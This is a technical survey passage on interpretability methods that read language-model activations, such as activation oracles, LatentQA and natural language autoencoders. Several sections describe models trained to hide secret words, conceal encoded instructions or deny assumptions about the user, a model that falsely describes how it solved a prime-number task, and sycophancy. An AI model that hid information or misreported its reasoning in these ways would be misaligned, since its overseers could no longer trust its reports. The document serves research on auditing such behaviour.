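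On simple yes-or-no classification questions, their readers were about equally accurate at all three training depths, and they stayed accurate at 33% and 66%, which were not used in training. Accuracy was much worse at 0% and 10%. Activations from such early layers contain less information about the text as a whole, and they are also unlike anything in the training data. This test can't separate the two causes, but training another reader on early layers would help.

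The source layer matters more when the answer isn't in the text. Moving the source layer from 50% to 75% depth lowered scores on the three tests of uncovering secrets. Work by Ghandeharioun and colleagues may explain why. They found that untrained patching did worse than linear probes mostly in later layers, and they suggest that the vectors there shift towards predicting the next token, which makes other attributes harder to extract. In a model trained to avoid saying its secret, the next token is likely to be part of an evasive reply.

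A classification test is therefore a poor guide to the best layer for an audit.

### How many positions to pass

The reading model can receive the activation from one token or the activations from a sequence of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues compared both. For the single-token version, they picked a token where the relevant information was likely to collect, such as the last token of a person's name for questions about that person. For the Taboo models and the models that assume a user's gender, they used the token that opens the assistant's reply.

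The full sequence did better on every evaluation except Taboo, where the single token did better. A reader trained only on questions about system prompts went from 4.4% to 21.6% on Taboo when it received one activation instead of all of them. This is probably because the Taboo prompt is a demand for the secret word, so most of its activations represent a demand. The token that opens the reply comes just before the model has to produce a hint or an evasion, and the secret word is relevant to both.

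A single position is hard to choose in a real audit, though. The researchers could compare positions because they knew the secrets, but an auditor has no correct answers to check against. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using the full sequence by default. A drawback is that a long run of activations makes it easier for the reading model to recover the text and answer from that.

Varying the position in training also helps. For the single-token classification examples, Karvonen and colleagues pick the position at random from the last few tokens, because readers trained on a single position generalized poorly. The Claude version uses two to five activations in its multi-token training examples and the last three tokens of the prompt in the corresponding tests.

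### The same insertion without training

Patchscopes and *SelfIE* also use replacement, but they leave the second model's weights unchanged. Ghandeharioun and colleagues write the operation as

h̄ ← f(v)

where h̄ is the vector at a chosen position and layer of the second prompt, and f is an optional conversion. In most of their experiments f does nothing. The user's main means of dealing with the mismatch are then the wording of the prompt and the layer at which the vector goes in.

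Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote prompts to find out which next word an activation already predicts. Each prompt contains several random tokens, each written twice with an arrow between the copies, and ends with the activation. The examples lead the model to repeat whatever token the activation represents. From layer 10 upwards, this method beat the logit lens and a trained version of it on all four models tested.

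To read attributes, Patchscopes used prompts such as "The largest city in x" and replaced the vector at x with one taken from the last word of "United States". Patching found a country's currency, for example, 51% of the time, against 18% for a linear probe. But the scoring favored patching, because an answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 generated tokens for any injection layer. The model, GPT-J, has 28 layers, so patching had 28 attempts while the probe had one. The result is good evidence that the information can be recovered from the activation, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the 28 outputs to believe.

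The same caution applies to an experiment on two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created a certain programming language. Patching the result of the first step into the second raised accuracy from 20% to 50%. But the test set had only 46 questions, and a question counted as correct if any combination of source and injection layer worked.

Late injection can also make the output worse. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had models describe people and things from their activations, using the same layer for source and injection. The descriptions improved over the first five layers, then slowly got worse. The researchers suspect that the original "x" in the lower layers contaminates the text, since later tokens can still attend to it. This would affect long answers more than one-word ones. A trained reader can avoid the problem by injecting at the bottom, but an untrained model has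 never processed a middle-layer vector there.

*SelfIE* follows the same pattern, using a prompt that contains a placeholder and asks the model to summarize the message at that position. The user can also choose the injection layer. In a comparison of several methods, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) adapts SelfIE by copying one activation into five consecutive placeholders, which makes the vector more prominent in the prompt without rescaling it.

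Training the reader greatly improves accuracy even when the insertion rule is the same. Pan and colleagues tested both approaches on Gemma-3-4b by giving the model a hidden instruction to imitate a famous person or character, then having each method identify the persona from 25 candidates. *SelfIE* was right 24% of the time on an easy list and 16% on a hard one, while their trained reader reached 90% and 80%. On the currency question, with Llama-3-8B, untrained patching scored 24% and the trained reader 87%. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise says fine-tuning addresses the mismatch, but lists the reader's ability to generalize as an open problem.

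A model may score low on untrained patching even if it can interpret the vector. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models scored near chance on yes-or-no questions about activations, and they think the prompt format was probably the cause. A different wording or injection layer might have worked, but finding it would have required examples with known answers.

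## Training a reader on questions with known answers

To train a reader, researchers need activations paired with correct statements about them. Nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and write down what they mean, so researchers choose texts they already know something about, run the target on them, and assume that the activations reflect that knowledge. This assumption is sometimes wrong, and much of the later work on these readers has been a search for questions for which it holds.

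### Hiding the instructions

In LatentQA, the answers come from instructions given to the target. Pan and colleagues put an instruction, called the control, before an ordinary user message, called the stimulus. In their example, the control is "Imagine you are a pirate", the stimulus is "What color is the sky?", and the reply is "It be blue, matey". Another language model then writes a question about the reply, "How will the assistant speak?", and its answer, "Like a pirate".

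The target processes the whole prompt, but the program captures activations only at the tokens of "What color is the sky?" Removing the pirate control would leave these words unchanged but would change their vectors, because attention copies information from the control into them. The reader gets the vectors v and the question q, and training reduces the same loss as in the film-review example, −log p(answer | v, q).

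The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that at the start the reader gives "Like" a probability of 0.2, "a" 0.9 and "pirate" 0.05. The product is 0.009 and the loss is 4.7. Later in training the three probabilities might be 0.6, 0.95 and 0.7, which gives a loss of 0.9. Nearly 30% of the drop comes from "Like", which the reader can learn from the question alone, since many answers about ways of speaking begin with that word. Only the improvement on "pirate" requires the activations, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the reader is using them.

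Pan and colleagues found that readers trained on a simple version of this data often failed to generalize. One cause is that a reader given the activations at the control's own tokens can recover the word "pirate" from them and ignore everything else. Pan and colleagues therefore hide the control's activations in some training examples and give the reader activations from the stimulus and the reply instead. Other examples use activations from the control, so that the reader can handle different inputs. Even without the control's activations, a reader could recover "matey" from the reply's activations and guess "pirate".

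The target also doesn't always follow the control. If Llama is told to talk like a pirate but answers "The sky is blue", the label "Like a pirate" is wrong. Pan and colleagues word the control more emphatically and have a stronger model write the replies, which makes the labels more reliable. But the target then processes words it might never have generated, and its activations may differ from those it would have when writing its own reply.

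OpenAI's o1-preview generated the data by writing several thousand controls, expanding each into a dialog, and describing each dialog in questions and answers. Some questions ask for the control itself and others ask what follows from it. The set has 16,732 items, made up of 4,670 goals (such as using alliteration in the next sentence), 3,359 personas and 8,703 cases in which the control supplies a piece of information.

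### How well the LatentQA reader worked

In the persona test described earlier, the reader received only the activations of the user's messages. With Llama-3-8B, it identified the right persona in 100% of cases from a mixed list of 25 and in 92% from a list of 25 scientists. None of the personas had appeared in its training. GPT-4, which received the whole dialog including the replies, did 2.7 percentage points worse on the mixed list and 18.7 points worse on the scientists. The larger gap on the scientists may arise because two scientists can give very similar replies. In one dialog, the assistant was playing Claude Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing just as well, but the reader gave details specific to Shannon.

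The procedure favored the methods being tested, though. GPT-4 matched the reader's answers to the list of candidates, and whenever GPT-4 picked the wrong one, the method got another dialog. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell when another dialog is needed. Pan and colleagues also knew that all the candidates were scientists when they asked about the assistant's "most famous discovery."

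In the test on facts such as a country's currency, the reader's average accuracy was 32 percentage points higher than that of linear probes. But Pan and colleagues took the probe results from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had probed GPT-J, an older model, so the margin reflects differences between the models as well as the methods. The probes still did better on one of the six questions, the position an athlete plays, with 76% accuracy to the reader's 65%.

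Larger models did better. A 1-billion-parameter Llama reading its own activations identified 30% of the mixed personas and 12% of the scientists, while a 3-billion-parameter one identified 96% and 88%. The target and the reader both increased in size, so the experiment can't show whether larger targets have more readable activations or larger readers are better at reading them. The loss on new controls also fell each time Pan and colleagues increased the training data, from a quarter of the controls to half to all of them.

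### A broader mixture

Karvonen and colleagues kept the LatentQA questions, which they call system-prompt questions, and added two much larger sources of examples. They drew 64,000 examples from the LatentQA data, presumably by using several questions from each dialog.

| Kind of example | Number | Text the target reads | What the reader must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Chats under a special instruction | A free answer, such as "Formal and professional" |
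| Yes-or-no questions | 336,000 | Seven labelled datasets, 48,000 examples from each | "Yes" or "No" |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Half web pages, half chats | The tokens just before or after the activations |

The yes-or-no questions come from datasets built for other purposes. They cover true and false statements, relations between things, film reviews, gender, logical inference, names in a sentence and verb tense. Each label becomes the answer to a question such as "Is this statement true?" The target reads the statement, and the program captures vectors from near the end of the statement. Karvonen and colleagues mostly use a single vector, because a reader given the vectors for a whole sentence could often recover the text and classify that instead.

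Predicting nearby text needs no labels at all. The program takes some activations from the middle of a passage and asks the reader for the tokens that came before or after them. The passage itself contains the right answer, so any collection of text can supply as many examples as one likes. The tokens to be predicted never overlap with those that supply the activations. (The paper gives two ranges both for the number of consecutive vectors and for the number of tokens to predict, 1 to 20 in the main text and 1 to 50 in the appendix, and a revised version still contains both. Anyone reproducing the recipe should check the released code.)

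Karvonen and colleagues did not tune the mixture's proportions much. They also tried training the reader to explain sparse autoencoder features, but left this out because the results were mixed.

### Models that keep secrets

The most demanding tests used models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained in 2025 to keep secrets. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models, not from fine-tuned ones.

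The twenty Taboo models have secret words such as "gold" and "moon". The gender models assume that the user is male (or, in other versions, female), adapt their answers accordingly, and deny the assumption when asked. The hidden-instruction models receive an instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and have learned to follow it without revealing it. The training data of the Taboo and gender models was 90% ordinary chat, to make the secret harder to find from crude traces of the fine-tuning.

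In each test, the target receives a direct demand for the secret: "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The target gives a harmless reply. The oracle receives the activations from the whole prompt, along with one question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

Karvonen and colleagues compare the oracles with ten methods that Cywiński and colleagues had tested. Five are white-box methods, which use the target's internals, and five are black-box, which use only its inputs and outputs. The best white-box methods used the logit lens for the secret word and the hidden instruction, and sparse autoencoders for gender. The best black-box method made the target continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is".

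The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best white-box method, and recovered the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also beat the white-box methods on the gender test. It matched or beat the black-box methods, which don't look inside the model, on two of the three tests but did worse on the third.

The oracle's 21% accuracy on the secret word is low, but it is well above what the oracle could get by giving the same word every time. That would be right for one of the twenty models, or 5%, if all the words are different. The oracle must therefore have got some information about the individual secrets from the activations. The white-box baseline's 4% is no better than the constant guess.

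The hidden-instruction test provides less evidence of deep reading than the secret-word test. The secret word appears nowhere in the target's prompt, but the hidden instruction is there in encoded form, so an oracle could in principle recover the encoded text from the activations and decode it itself.

Some details of the method also affect the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for the oracle in each test and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Selecting a question this way is normal practice, and the earlier methods had also been tuned by hand, but it requires knowing the secrets of some similar models. They copied the baseline scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods. For the hidden instructions, they used GPT-4.1 to shorten the oracle's conversational answers to the phrase that the scoring required.

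### Variety and quantity

An oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions came within the standard error of the best white-box method on all three secret-keeping tests. To find out what the rest of the data added, Karvonen and colleagues trained one version on these questions alone, another on these and the yes-or-no questions, and a third on the full mixture. They compared the versions on twelve combinations of model and test, including secrets, new classification tasks and invented biographies. The full mixture did best in ten and was within error of the best in the other two. The gain was much larger on the tests with Qwen3-8B than on the original secret-keeping tests.

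Each step added more examples as well as new kinds of examples, so this comparison can't say which of the two helped. Karvonen and colleagues separated them in part by training three more oracles for Qwen3-8B:

| Training data | Examples | Share that predicts nearby text |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt and yes-or-no questions | 400,000 | 0% |
| All three kinds, cut down | 400,000 | 60% |
| All three kinds, complete | 1,000,000 | 60% |

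The cut-down mixture beat the set without nearby-text prediction on most measures, even though it had only 160,000 labelled question-and-answer examples instead of 400,000. The complete mixture did best overall. Variety and quantity therefore both seem to help, at least on this model.

It's less clear what kind of variety matters. Predicting nearby text is a new task, but it also adds web pages and chats, while the yes-or-no questions mostly use short sentences. An experiment that used new texts in the old tasks could separate the effect of the task from the effect of the texts. Going from 400,000 to a million examples also lengthens training, so some of the gain could come from the additional updates.

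Others have replicated the basic result. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the recipe unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On types of question it was not trained on, the oracle scored 92.5% for identifying a language, 85.3% for the topic of a news story and 84.1% for telling singular from plural, where guessing gives 50%. These scores are close to the 80% to 99% it scored on the training tasks.

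*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that LatentQA's released code and checkpoint did not reproduce the method, so it leaves LatentQA out of its comparison. This is one team's experience, and other teams have trained their own LatentQA readers, but their versions can differ from the original in ways that affect a comparison. For example, the training code for the LatentQA baseline in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* was supposed to lower the learning rate gradually, but it updated the rate only once per pass through the data, so the rate hardly changed. A low score for "LatentQA" in a later paper may therefore partly reflect how that paper's team trained it.

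### Answers without reliable confidence

Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrong without expressing doubt. No training example has "I can't tell" as the correct answer, so the oracles have learned to answer even when the activation they receive lacks the relevant information.

Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't solve this. In one experiment, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* finds that the confidence an oracle states barely predicts whether its answer is right. The paper also cites another 2026 study, which tested the released Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks and identified the lack of calibration training as one of three fixable causes of the problems it found.

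The probabilities behind an answer can be more informative than the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a test in which the original Qwen oracle had to detect whether the target was being sycophantic (telling users what they wanted to hear). Its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, because it tended to say "No" whatever the question. But when a sycophantic case and an honest one were picked at random, it gave "Yes" a higher score for the sycophantic case 83% of the time. Someone with a few labelled examples could move the threshold for "Yes" and get useful answers from the same oracle.

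For free-form answers, the researchers suggest asking the same question ten times with some randomness and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word test, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. (This test used a single activation, so the score isn't comparable with the 21% above.) The filter kept an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. Per 100 cases, that means keeping about 18 right answers and one wrong one, and discarding roughly 28 right ones. The filter is worth using for an auditor who needs to rely on the remaining answers, but it won't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

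### Better questions

The same paper, from a team that includes Karvonen, argues that the LatentQA questions encourage guessing. Many ask for a detail of a complicated prompt, and the vectors the oracle receives may not contain that detail. Training therefore rewards a plausible guess, or a vague answer that is rarely entirely wrong. The questions are also about what the user wrote, while auditors usually want to know what the model is working out.

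The team built a new set of questions from the target's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a chain of thought, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part. It tries to choose one that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations there. For example, if the target is about to notice a wrong sign in an equation, Sonnet could ask whether it will go back and correct something, and which step. The oracle gets activations from before the correction. The later text provides the answer, as it does in predicting nearby tokens, but the question is about something specific. Sonnet still has to judge whether the activations contain the answer, and the researchers warn that language models aren't very good at writing or grading such questions.

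AObench is a set of eleven tests for comparing training recipes. The tests cover hidden words and personas, arithmetic, backtracking, vagueness and invented details. Scores are adjusted so that chance performance is zero.

| Recipe for Qwen3-8B | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original, but predicting text that the target wrote itself | 0.274 |
| Original, but with the new questions | 0.310 |
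| All changes together | 0.435 |

The full recipe also takes activations from five neighboring layers, 21 to 25 out of 36, instead of one layer at a time from three depths. Layer 22 alone scored 0.025 higher than layer 18, and using all five layers raised the score further, especially for finding differences between models. Extra layers make the oracle's prompt longer and training slower, so the researchers suggest a single layer at about 65% depth as a faster alternative. The last change doubles the injection strength.

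The gain from the target's own text was small. The researchers consider ordinary web text a poor source because the preceding words are often enough to predict what comes next, without any information about the model's internal state. They say the original recipe used only such text, but Karvonen and colleagues report that half of it was chat. Those chats come from a collection published in 2023, before Qwen3 existed, so the target did not write them. The full recipe doesn't allow a clean comparison either, because the new questions also use text that the target wrote.

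The score for how specific the answers were rose from 0.076 to 0.205, and a combined score for avoiding false claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The second score fell at first, because an oracle that makes concrete claims has more chances to be wrong. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes both problems, vagueness and false claims. The researchers call the improvement in capability marginal but the new oracle more pleasant to use, which seems about right. The same team wrote the training questions and assembled the tests, and both draw heavily on chains of thought, so some of the gain may come from the closer match between them. However, most of the individual tests improved, including some borrowed from earlier work.

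Giving the oracle activations from more positions also helped. The team asked the oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning and graded its answers out of 5. The original oracle scored 1.26 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last fifty. False claims fell roughly in line with the increase in activations.

Several other ideas did not work. Training on narrow tasks brought the oracle up to the accuracy of a linear probe on those tasks, but never significantly above it. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers was unstable and often collapsed into repetitive output. Reinforcement learning, in which a language model graded the oracle's answers, improved some scores and lowered others. The researchers think the main obstacle is that the grading model can't reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones. Training on one task at a time made the oracle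 forget the others, so they recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks.

Training can also make an oracle fail to report particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* studies these blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, and distinguishes whether an activation represents a concept from whether the oracle can describe it. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the target model isn't representing it.

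### Every layer at once, and other sources of answers

A newer recipe by Choi and colleagues supplies activations from every layer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses it to train an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B. Each layer's activation goes into the matching layer of the oracle at the placeholder tokens. This keeps every vector at its original depth, and the prompt doesn't need more placeholders for the extra layers.

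The training data is different too. Questions about the user make up 37.5% of it, predicting nearby web text another 37.5%, predicting the target's replies 20%, and predicting the next step in the target's chain of thought 5%. The run has 4,500 updates of 64 examples each, or 288,000 examples, less than a third of the original million. The adapter is also smaller, with rank 16 instead of 64. With so many changes, a better score than the original's wouldn't show that the layers alone were responsible.

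A drawback of supplying every layer is that the oracle can probably recover the target's text easily, because vectors from the lowest layers mostly identify the tokens. It may then answer from the text, as a reader could when it accidentally inherited the target's cache.

Another approach derives the training answers from the activations. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues do this with a system called Oracle Lens. They train a network to turn a written concept into an activation, then use it to build a dictionary of directions, each paired with a phrase. They break the target's activations down into these directions and use the matching phrases as the correct answers for training the oracle. Finally, they refine the oracle based on how well the activation can be reconstructed from its output. This method doesn't assume that an activation contains whatever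 its prompt was about, but it has to be repeated for each new target, and errors in the dictionary become errors in the labels.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

All these readers can give an answer without any indication of which part of the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to make the answers traceable by forcing them through a short list of concepts. Their system has an encoder, which turns each activation into such a list, and a reader, which sees the list and the question but never the activation:

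a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

The activation a comes from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and has 4,096 numbers. The trained parameters W₁ and b turn it into 32,768 scores, one for each concept. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The trained matrix W₂ converts the result back to 4,096 numbers, which enter the reader at layer 0. The reader is a copy of the target with a LoRA adapter.

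The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions rather than for one in particular.

Training starts with passages of web text, each cut into three segments of 16 tokens. The target reads the first two segments, the encoder compresses the target's activations from the second, and the reader predicts the third. The usual token-prediction loss trains the encoder and the reader together. As in the nearby-text task for activation oracles, this needs no labels.

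Without intervention, many concepts stop being used. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third stopped appearing among the top 16. Huang and colleagues added a second loss that moves the unused concepts that most closely match the current activation towards it. This kept over 90% of concepts in use.

They then froze the encoder and trained the reader on questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. These labels are better founded than LatentQA's because the target's behavior provides at least some evidence that it holds the assumption. The target answers several questions about each dialog, and the dataset includes the dialog only if the target's answers consistently reflect the assumption.

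The system did much worse than a LatentQA reader on two attributes held out of training, gender and age, when its first stage was short, and about as well when that stage ran for 36 million tokens or more. Using a ready-made sparse autoencoder as the encoder worked poorly, so the two parts need to be trained together. However, a sparse autoencoder with 50 active features did better on longer runs when used only as a dictionary of concepts. Concept quality also levels off somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens, which limits how much more data alone would help.

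### What the bottleneck costs and what it allows

Huang and colleagues tried the system on three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information. They asked variants of "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" and checked whether the answer mentioned the harmful action. When the request was disguised as a dream, the concept reader mentioned it 50% of the time, and every other method did so less than 30% of the time. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the limit of 16 concepts at test time more than tripled the concept reader's score, although the reader had never received unfiltered activations in training. For each method, Huang and colleagues reported the score from the best of three wordings of the question.

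In another test, the target had to find a large prime number, and the prompt included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the target usually described a clever method it had made up. The readers revealed the hint much more often. The version without the bottleneck did best, with the LatentQA reader close behind. The bottleneck reduced accuracy here too, though by less with longer training.

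The reader trained with a bottleneck often beat the LatentQA reader even after Huang and colleagues removed the bottleneck, which gave the two readers the same architecture. The researchers suggest that training on short lists of concepts makes the reader more sensitive to finer details.

In return, the bottleneck gives researchers a way to check a surprising answer. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety. But when Huang and colleagues asked the reader whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the reader mentioned legal liability about half the time. They looked at the active concepts and, in 48 of 50 cases, found one whose description included legal contexts. That description also covers full stops, circumstances of responsibility and references to future events, so finding the concept active is only weak support for the reader's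 answer.

A second case is more convincing because the reader's explanation agrees with an earlier experiment that changed the target's behavior. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When asked what non-numerical ideas the model was considering, the reader mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of cases. 9/11 does come after 9/9 in a calendar. Meng and colleagues had earlier traced the same error to neurons associated with dates and corrected the answer by suppressing those neurons.

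## Training a reader and a writer together by reconstruction

The readers in the previous section all learn from answers that come from outside the activation, such as an instruction, a label or the next stretch of text. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the reader describes an activation and the writer rebuilds it from that description alone. Both networks train on the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Because the original activation serves as the correct answer, researchers can train on any text they can run through the target model.

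Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar system in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later built one at Anthropic, and Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method.

### What training minimizes

Let h be the activation, z the description that the reader writes, and ĥ the vector that the writer produces from z. The loss is the average squared distance

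L = average of |h − ĥ|²

over the activations in the training corpus and the descriptions the reader samples for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before computing the error, which keeps training stable.

A squared distance is hard to interpret without knowing how spread out the activations are. The researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error of always guessing the mean activation h̄:

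FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the writer rebuilds them as (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.20, which average 0.14. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72. A writer that always produced the mean would score 0, and one that swapped the two activations would score −3.

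Published scores don't always use this definition. In *nanoNLA-gemma4-rl*, the documentation for an open autoencoder, ceselder uses it but warns that computing the baseline another way would raise the score by about 10 percentage points.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction only shows that the text carries enough information to identify the activation, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. If NLA descriptions are readable and informative, this is largely because of how training begins and how far the reader is allowed to move from that starting point.

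### The two networks

The reader is a full copy of the target, and the writer is a copy of the target cut off after layer l, together with its affine map. The writer's prompt presents the description as a text to summarize and stops where the summary would begin. The writer uses the vector at the prompt's last token, which can contain information from the whole description.

Šekrst and Geld explain that the writer needs the affine map because the vector at the end of its prompt, where the model has just read a description, lies in a different region of the space from the vector it has to reproduce, which is the same layer's state partway through the original text. The map takes vectors from the first region to the second.

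Cutting the copy short makes the writer smaller than the reader. In kitft's *NLA Models*, a collection of released autoencoders, the writer for Llama-3.3-70B stops at layer 53 and has 47 billion parameters, while the reader has 71 billion. For Gemma-3-27B, the writer has 19 billion parameters and the reader has 27 billion.

### The warm start

Training both networks from plain copies of the target is unstable, because an untrained reader writes nonsense. The main training phase can only select among descriptions the reader already produces. If all of them are nonsense, none helps the writer much, and the differences in their reconstruction errors are mostly noise. Starting from random weights would be even worse, because the reader would first have to learn to produce language.

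A rising FVE doesn't rule out this problem. In some early runs without a warm start, FVE increased while the text degenerated into garble.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and collect the target's activation at the last token. They prompt Claude Opus 4.5 to describe the four or five features of each truncated text that would be most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. The last feature has to concern the very end of the text.

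In one example, a passage on Korean history breaks off partway through the word "Joseon". Claude writes that the name of the dynasty needs completing, that the story is moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting, and that the style is formal, like a chronicle. Claude guesses what a model would be processing from the text alone, without ever receiving the activation.

The reader then learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the writer learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that Claude's guesses introduce unknown biases. They mostly use web-like text, where Claude has no assistant persona to speculate about, but they haven't carefully studied whether this helps. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings persists through the rest of training.

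### One step of the main phase

After the warm start, each training step looks like this:

```
take a batch of activations from the target
for each activation h:
    the reader samples several descriptions z
    the writer turns each z into a reconstruction ĥ
    error = |h − ĥ|²

update the writer: one gradient step to reduce the error
update the reader: make the better descriptions more likely
```

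The writer's update is ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets.

The reader's update is harder because its output consists of separate words. A gradient gives the effect of a small change in a number, but there is no small change from "rabbit" to another word. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, which samples descriptions, scores them and adjusts the reader's weights to favor the ones with higher scores. In its basic form, the score, or reward, is the negative error:

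r = −|h − ĥ|²

For the open models, they use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several descriptions of the same activation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose four descriptions give errors of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. The mean reward is −0.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.06, so the advantages Aᵢ are roughly +0.8, +0.8, 0 and −1.6. Training makes the first two descriptions more likely and the last one less likely. The reader isn't penalized for an activation that is hard to describe, because each description is compared only with the others in its group.

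A weakness of this method is that it gives each description a single score, so a high score reinforces any false sentences along with the useful ones.

The two updates happen in parallel, but no gradients pass between them. The reader's update uses the writer as a fixed scorer, and the writer's update doesn't change the reader's weights.

### Keeping the text readable

Without a restraint, the reader could move away from ordinary English whenever this reduced the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

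r′ = r − β · log(p(z | h) / p₀(z | h))

Here p is the probability that the current reader assigns to the description, and p₀ is the probability it assigned after the warm start. The average of the logarithm over sampled descriptions is the KL divergence. A description that was very unlikely after the warm start therefore has to reduce the error by a lot to outweigh the penalty. The penalty helps preserve the writing style, but it doesn't measure whether the description is true. Several open versions set β to 0.01.

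The researchers also use the negative logarithm of the error as the reward, instead of the negative error, to handle Gemma-3-27B's outlier norms. Halving the error then raises the reward by the same amount whether the error falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2, so a few huge errors have less influence.

Now that every activation has length 1, that reason no longer applies. Informal experiments suggest the logarithm may even be harmful. Removing it made training slower and slightly lowered scores on a chain-of-thought test, but the descriptions were substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

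### Results and cost

The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so if going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds 0.1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about another 0.1.

For Gemma-3-27B, the main phase raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each. *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* reports an FVE of 0.752 for the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, measured on the autoencoder's training data.

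Open projects have trained autoencoders with less hardware. ceselder trained a pair of LoRA adapters on Gemma-4-26B for 500 steps, using six of Nvidia's newer B200 processors. FVE rose from 33% to between 51% and 55% on a test set of only 20 prompts, but was about 44% on training batches. According to its documentation, the model is a research artifact, and nobody has verified that the code reproduces the original results. *qwen3.6 27b nla rl* reports about 440 seconds per step for a larger run on six B200s, or about 12 hours per 100 steps.

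Much of this time goes to generating descriptions. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* shortens them by subtracting λ times their token count from the reward. On Qwen3-8B, λ = 0.001 reduced the length by 28% and left FVE almost unchanged. At λ = 0.002, the descriptions were about 40% shorter and FVE fell by only 0.015.

Much of a standard description may therefore contribute little to reconstruction. However, some of the reduction in length came from terser wording, and the experiment doesn't show how much. At a much higher penalty, λ = 0.03, the reader usually wrote only the last few words of the source text. These words help rebuild the vector but add little for an auditor, who already has the source text.

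### Chalnev's version

Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* uses the idea from machine translation that a sentence translated into another language and back should be close to the original. Chalnev applies this to activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, halfway through the model. The reader and writer are separate LoRA adapters, each of rank 64.

| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Chalnev |
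|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Summaries written by Claude | About 50,000 LatentQA and token-prediction examples |
| Writer's output | Vector at the last token, after an affine map | Weighted average of the vectors at all tokens |
| Score | Squared error, with a logarithm | Cosine similarity |
| KL penalty relative to | The reader after the warm start | The original model, without the reader's prompt or the activation |
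| Length of description | About 500 tokens | 128 tokens |

The choice between squared error and cosine similarity as the score probably matters little. If h and ĥ both have length 1, then |h − ĥ|² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so both scores rank descriptions in the same order.

The warm start may matter much more. Chalnev suspects that reconstruction reinforces whatever the reader does at the start, whether describing the activation or guessing the source text. Chalnev's reader had been trained to predict text, and it usually guesses at the context. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it describes Sarah giving away marbles.

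After 4,000 training steps, the rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals. In a pool of 1,000 activations, the vector rebuilt from a description was closest to the correct original 95.7% of the time. Chalnev says this mostly confirms that the cycle works, and doesn't show that the descriptions are good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the result as the earliest evidence that this kind of training can identify activations without describing them.

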